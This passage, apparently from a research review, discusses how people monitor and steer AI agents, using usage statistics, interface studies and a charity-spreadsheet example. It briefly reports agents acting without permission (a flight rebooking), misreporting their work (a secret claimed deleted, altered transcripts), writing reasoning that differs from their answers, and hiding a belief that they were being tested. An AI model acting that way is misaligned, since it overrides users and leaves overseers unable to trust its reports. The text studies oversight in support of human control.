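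Claude also gives users control by asking them questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Claude most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while people most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32% of interruptions). How much control users have therefore depends partly on whether the agent asks when it needs their input. Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

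Anthropic also had Claude examine nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where approving every step is less practical. Only 0.8% of actions, about 8,000 in this sample, appeared irreversible. Manual checks showed that Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so the true percentages may be lower. But some companies may also have people review the results later, which Anthropic can't see.

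### Length of unattended work

The median turn of unattended work in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. But the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It rose steadily instead of jumping when new models came out, which suggests that users' habits and product changes mattered as well as the models' abilities. Turn length is a rough measure of independence, because a faster model can do the same work in less time.

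*The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI employees at the 99th percentile of use ran about 71 hours of agent turns in an average day with Codex, the company's coding agent. That is equivalent to three agents working around the clock. Outside customers used Codex far less intensively. Someone running three agents can't give each one as much attention as someone running only one, even if the agents all have the same permissions.

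### Who plans and who carries out the plan

Approvals and running times don't show who makes the important decisions. For Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a model listed the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and attributed each to the person or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan.

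A single score would hide this split between planning and execution. If a session had ten planning decisions and ten execution decisions, a typical user would make seven of the planning decisions and two of the execution decisions, or 45% of the total. That looks like an equal partnership (H3), although the person led the planning and Claude led the execution. The experts in the 2025 survey had put computer programmers mostly at H1, where AI does the whole task. A year later, with better models, people still decided most of what to build.

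Users who knew more about the subject got more work out of each instruction. Claude took about five actions per prompt from a novice and about twelve per prompt from an expert. Expert sessions were also about twice as likely to end in success that the model could verify, such as passing tests. This suggests that people can hand over much of the execution and still contribute a great deal. However, the model rated expertise partly on how precisely people gave directions and whether they corrected Claude, so its ratings may partly reflect how well the session was going.

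### Task complexity as a measure of autonomy

Wang and colleagues rank agents by the longest task each agent reliably completes unaided. They count a task's steps with software that groups an agent's recorded clicks and commands into small units, each with a purpose, such as adjusting the fonts in a slide deck's titles.

With this measure, an agent can automate a small task but only assist with a larger one that contains it. In their example, an agent might write a sorting program by itself but only help a lecturer prepare a class on algorithms. Task size could also explain part of the variation among slide-deck conversations, since formatting ten slides is a smaller job than working out what a presentation should argue.

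Wang and colleagues applied the measure to recordings of agents attempting test tasks. Success fell sharply as the number of steps rose, even in software engineering, where agents performed best. Agents also did better at self-contained work than at finding information or coordinating with other people. The exact limits will have moved as models improved, but they still depend on the kind of work.

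The number of steps is only part of what makes a task hard. Wang and colleagues couldn't reliably measure how much the steps depend on each other or how often conditions change, so their measure may rate filling in a long form as more complex than settling a dispute between two coworkers. As a check, they had a model compare tasks at neighbouring levels, and it rated the one with more steps as more complex in 82.6% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. The measure works reasonably well for sorting tasks into broad bands, but a difference of one step means little.

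### One tool at several levels

Claude Code can operate at several levels of Feng and colleagues' five-level scale for agents in a single afternoon, even with the same model. A new user who approves each action is an approver, at Level 4. An experienced user who has turned on automatic approval is closer to an observer, at Level 5. When Claude pauses for the user to choose between two approaches, the user becomes a consultant, at Level 3.

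The highest level the settings allow would help a security reviewer work out what might go wrong, but would be a poor guide to how closely people check the work. Anthropic concludes that autonomy is "not a fixed property of a model or system" and also depends on the user's oversight and the product's design. Here "autonomy" means how independently an agent acts in practice, not what it is allowed to do.

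Users also seem to want to control more than one aspect of how AI works with them. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey of 289 people in the United States, found that they distinguished how much of a task the AI should do, how closely they wanted to work with it, how much it should lead and who should have the final say. In their written answers, many were happy for AI to do much of a task as long as a person kept oversight or the final decision.

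A level can still be useful as a setting for a particular task. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks at different levels of the Human Agency Scale in *HAS-Bench*. In one example, a customer wants to move a booking to the cheapest economy flights. Working alone, the agent kept the original business-class cabin and changed the booking without permission. As an equal partner, it asked about the cabin, confirmed the choice and got approval before making the change. It also succeeded with the person leading, but needed 50% more turns.

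Equal partnership succeeded on up to 65.4% of the tasks that the agent had failed when working alone. Adding more human involvement brought smaller gains and sometimes made the results worse. The most useful kind of help and the best time to give it varied with the problem and the person, so a setting that suits one user may be wrong for another doing the same task.

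## How can people follow, anticipate and redirect an AI agent?

A user who can follow and redirect an agent's work doesn't have to decide in advance how involved to be. She can leave the agent alone and step in when something looks wrong. Designers can use the interdependence analysis table from robotics to work out what she needs to see, anticipate and change in a particular job.

For example, a charity's fundraising manager might give an agent a spreadsheet of donations and ask it to find out which of last year's appeals did best and email the answer to the trustees. In the illustrative ratings below, the agent is the performer and the manager is the supporter. The last column, permission, is not in the original table.

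| Capacity | Agent | Manager's help | May the agent go ahead alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know what the trustees want to learn | Orange | Orange | No |
| Clean the data | Yellow | Yellow | Yes, on a copy |
| Calculate the totals | Green | Red | Yes |
| Upload the data to an online charting service | Green | Red | No |
| Judge whether the result is plausible | Yellow | Yellow | Yes |
| Choose the recipients and attachments | Yellow | Yellow | It may propose them |
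| Send the email | Green | Red | No |

The colours mean the same as they did for the robots. Orange means the agent needs the manager's help, yellow means her help would make it more reliable, and green means it can work alone.

The agent can't tell from the spreadsheet whether the trustees care about the total raised or about what was left after printing and postage, so the manager has to tell it. It might also treat blank amounts as zero, although she knows the old database sometimes lost the figure. The designer can't treat sending the email as the safest row just because any agent is able to do it, since nobody can recall an email that has given donors' addresses to the wrong people.

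The manager therefore needs to see how the agent handled the odd entries and who will receive what. She needs to know that it will stop before uploading or sending anything. She also needs to be able to change a cleaning rule and have the agent redo everything that depends on it.

### Following the work

Agents can show users a plan before they start, progress reports while they work and a log of their actions. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that offers all three. Its agents browse the web, write code and handle files. The user has to accept a list of steps in ordinary language before the work starts. A progress bar then tracks the steps, and the details of each step collapse when it is finished. The user can also watch the agent's browser live or look back at screenshots.

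Twelve people tried the prototype for an hour, with three tasks running at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes and comparing the prices of aquarium tickets. One checked all the code and screenshots, while another only glanced at the results. Some found it easy to return to a task they had left, but others couldn't tell what they had missed. One participant noticed that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website and trusted it anyway. Another saw that it had found only five of six recipes and thought that was good enough. Users can see a mistake on a display and still not correct it, which matters more for a report to trustees than for a set of recipes.

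An agent's report may also differ from what it did. In the chaos study, for example, an agent said a secret was gone when the data was still recoverable. The charity's agent might report that it had "removed duplicates" when it had deleted regular donors who gave the same amount every month. The manager could check the summary against a log of the agent's actions, which would show the deleted rows. The agent should not be able to edit this log, because *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that the evaluation group METR found small alterations in about 7% of the agent transcripts it evaluated from a July 2026 security breach.

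A model's written reasoning isn't a reliable guide to its answer either. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) found 132 cases in which models, mostly small ones, made a mistake while carrying out a simple text procedure. In 42 of these, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote down a different one, so someone who checked only the reasoning would have missed the mistake.

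Newer models may also write down less of their reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out the steps. Researchers have built tools that turn a model's internal activity into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used one to find cases where Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team considers such tools useful but not yet reliable enough to be the primary defence. For now, the charity's manager will learn more from the action log, the cleaned data and the draft email.

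### What an average score hides

The manager also has to anticipate what the agent will do next and whether it will get it right. A plan shows the next steps, but only until the agent changes it. Lou and colleagues point out that an agent works out its path as it reacts to what it finds. When Mozannar and colleagues tested their system on a set of browser puzzles, it made a new plan in 52.9% of tasks. An interface therefore has to tell the manager when the plan changes. Magentic-UI asks users to accept the new plan, though three of the 12 participants found this excessive when they had just requested the change.

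Fixed rules about when an agent will ask for approval are easier to rely on than a language model's judgment. Magentic-UI always asks before an action that its developers have marked as irreversible, such as uploading a file, and never before a harmless one, such as scrolling. For actions in between, such as clicking a button, a language model judges whether to ask. A user can learn the first two rules quickly, but she can't be sure whether the agent will ask before clicking a particular button. Designers could at least set fixed rules for the few buttons that matter most, such as "Send" and "Pay".

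It is harder to anticipate whether the agent will be right. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The researchers used these answers to estimate how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each variant in a group four times. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try but averaged 86% on this stricter measure. Differences between models also grew, with Claude Opus 5.5 trailing GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and 29.4 points on the stricter measure.

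Users can't tell from an average score when to rely on an agent, because the score doesn't show where the mistakes are. Two agents might each be right 95% of the time. The first always misreads charts with overlapping lines, which make up 5% of its work, and gets everything else right. The second makes mistakes at random in 5% of its work. A user of the first agent can check the charts with overlapping lines and trust the rest, while a user of the second has to check everything or accept some mistakes.

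Real models make both kinds of mistake. On average, about half of the shortfall on the stricter measure came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the rest came from questions that it sometimes got right. Trying again helps only with the second kind. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on one try and got at least one of four tries right 97.9% of the time, so rerunning a question it had got wrong almost never produced the right answer.

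Users can't easily learn to avoid such mistakes, because they often follow no obvious pattern. When one of the top 12 models got at least one of the four variants in a group wrong, it usually got only one wrong (in 61% to 85% of such groups, depending on the model). An agent that has read three charts correctly may therefore still misread a similar fourth one. People also can't rely on their own sense of difficulty, because the types of question they found harder tended to be easier for the models (a correlation of −0.64). People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while counting objects was among the models' weakest skills. The charity's manager might carefully check the agent's statistics but overlook a miscount that she wouldn't have made herself.

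Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that had made at least one of several earlier models fail, so these percentages are not error rates for everyday work. The models also answered single questions without tools, whereas an agent can run code and may notice its own mistakes. But Kelly and colleagues cite Rabanser and colleagues (2026), who found that agents' consistency had improved more slowly than their accuracy. Before a designer rates "calculate the totals" green, it would make sense to run the agent several times on each of several similar spreadsheets and count the spreadsheets on which every run is right.

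### Changing the agent's course

People can direct an agent before, during or after a task. *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the trade-offs. Guidance beforehand can prevent serious mistakes but takes effort at the start. Guidance during the task lets the agent adapt, provided the user hears about problems in time. Feedback afterwards doesn't interrupt the task, but it can only improve later ones.

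*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) combined the first two in a document editor for scientists. The agent proposes a plan, and the scientist can edit the steps and assign each one to herself or to the agent. She can run the steps one at a time and correct the results as they appear. For instance, if she removes an irrelevant paper from the search results, the agent uses the corrected list in later steps.

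Sixteen researchers used Cocoa for one task from their own projects and a chatbot for another. Both systems had the same model and the same tools for searching scientific papers. The researchers found Cocoa easier to steer (median rating 4 out of 5, against 3 for the chatbot), and nobody rated it lower than the chatbot. With Cocoa, they spent 15% of the session working on the agent's results or doing steps themselves, compared with 3% for the nearest equivalent in the chatbot. They also spent less time just reading output (34% against 54%).

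Participants didn't rate Cocoa as significantly harder to use or significantly more useful. The study gives good evidence that people use finer control when they have it, but little evidence that they get better results. With only 16 people rating their own sessions, it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

In the lab, most participants gave every step to the agent, some because they were curious about what it would do. Seven of them later used Cocoa for a week on their own projects and kept more steps for themselves, such as strategic decisions and close reading of papers. One often kept the last step, which involved the project's main new idea, because they didn't trust the agent with something nobody had done before. Judging by the lab session alone, a designer would have underestimated how much of the work people wanted to keep.

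More involvement can also be tiring. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment by He and colleagues in which an agent planned and then acted. The agent performed significantly better when users got involved while it was acting, but this took a lot of mental effort.

Mozannar and colleagues tried to measure what a small amount of help could achieve, using a second language model to simulate the user. The simulated user had a human-written plan for each of 162 questions that might require web searches, files or code, and it could comment on the agent's plan and answer requests for help. The agent completed 30.3% of the tasks alone and 51.9% with the simulated user, although it asked for help in only 10% of them. However, the simulated user also supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks because the agent had not produced one. If all of these answers were correct, they could account for most of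 the gain of 21.6 percentage points. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and current agents would need less help with such questions.

The interviews with the 12 human users are less dated. Many users edited the plan to add preferences that an agent could not have known. Some paused the agent and took over its browser, for example when it chose Monday prices after they had asked for a weekend. But when users changed the plan partway through, the agent sometimes carried on as before. One user complained that it "had a set idea of what it wanted to do".

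After changing a plan, a user needs to see whether the agent has adopted the change, so good controls depend on a good display. Participants also asked for a way to return to a finished step and rerun the work from there, which Cocoa provides. When the agent asked for approval, several wanted an option besides yes and no. For example, the charity's manager might answer "yes, but take out the donors' names".

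Pausing works only if the user notices a problem in time, whereas permissions work even when nobody is watching. Magentic-UI lets users list the websites the agent may open, and the agent needs their approval to open any others. The charity's manager could let the agent read the spreadsheet and write drafts but give it no means of sending email. If other software enforces that limit, it protects her even when the agent misunderstands or fails to follow an instruction such as "don't email anyone yet".

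### The cost of approvals

Some users ask to approve every action, which sounds safe but takes time. If the charity's agent takes 40 actions and the manager needs 20 seconds to approve each one, she spends over 13 minutes on approvals. She could instead check only the two irreversible steps, uploading the data and sending the email. Even if she spent two minutes on each, she would save more than nine minutes and avoid 38 interruptions. These figures, like those in the next paragraph, are illustrative.

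Whether an action is worth checking depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose 1% of the agent's actions are wrong and the manager catches 80% of the wrong ones she reviews. Each check then prevents 0.008 mistakes on average. If a check takes 20 seconds, it saves time only if a mistake would take more than 20/0.008 = 2,500 seconds (about 42 minutes) to fix. She could correct a badly named column in a minute, so column names aren't worth checking. A leak of donors' addresses would do far more harm than the loss of 42 minutes.

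This calculation probably makes approving everything look better than it is, because it assumes that the manager reads the fortieth request as carefully as the first. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues warn in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) that repeated requests burden users, and that asking a person is ineffective if she lacks the context, time or expertise to decide. Half of the 12 people who tried Magentic-UI thought it didn't need to ask before adding an item to a shopping cart. They did want it to ask before risky actions such as paying, sending email or subscribing to something. Two people, though, preferred more approvals than were strictly necessary.

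Checking only the irreversible steps has a weakness too, because mistakes in earlier steps carry forward. The manager could undo the agent's choice to count blank amounts as zero, but if she doesn't know about it, she may approve an email with the wrong conclusion. The request for approval should show the decisions that shaped the result as well as the recipients and attachments. For example, it could show that the agent counted 312 blank amounts as zero and that leaving them out would put a different appeal first. The manager could judge that choice in less than a minute, without reading any code.

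### What the agent needs to know about the person

An agent can't decide when to ask just by checking whether an action is reversible. Mirsky and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant that may move a routine appointment without asking but should not cancel an important meeting. The assistant could reverse either change in the calendar, so it has to know which meetings matter to its user. It also has to distinguish lasting preferences from temporary constraints, and notice when priorities change. Someone who refuses evening meetings while a child is ill may accept them a week later.

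The agent also needs to know when the person is available. If the charity's manager will be in a meeting from two o'clock, the agent should ask about the blank amounts before then. Mirsky and colleagues describe methods for weighing the value of an answer against the disruption of asking, and for allowing for slow replies. If the manager doesn't reply, the agent could calculate the result both ways and leave the email as a draft, which would delay the report but wouldn't commit her to anything.

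Magentic-UI's coordinating agent reads a short written description of the user when deciding who should do each step. Under this description, the agent may ask about unclear requests but should try the other agents before asking the user for help. Mozannar and colleagues chose the wording by informally trying out the system, and they acknowledge that they had no clear signal of when it is right to interrupt. Several participants wanted the agent to ask more questions when their request was vague, such as what their budget was or whether they were vegan before it looked for restaurants. Two preferred to get several questions at once. The charity's agent could do this by asking at the start what the trustees want to know, what the blanks mean and who should receive the email.

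An agent can learn more about people if they share more, but not everyone wants to. In the same study, the agent wrongly assumed that one participant didn't live in Washington state when it looked up aquarium prices, while another participant was uneasy about giving it a zip code. A designer can reduce this conflict by having the agent ask only for what the job requires. The first participant could have said "I live in Washington" without giving an address, and the charity's manager can say that she is busy until three without sharing her calendar.

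People also need to be able to correct what an agent has inferred about them. Mirsky and colleagues propose that agents keep an explicit record of what they believe about a person, with the evidence for each belief and how uncertain it is. The charity's agent might record that the trustees want figures after postage, which the manager told it, and that they prefer short emails, which it guessed from two earlier messages. If the manager can read the record, she can correct the guess before the agent writes the next report.
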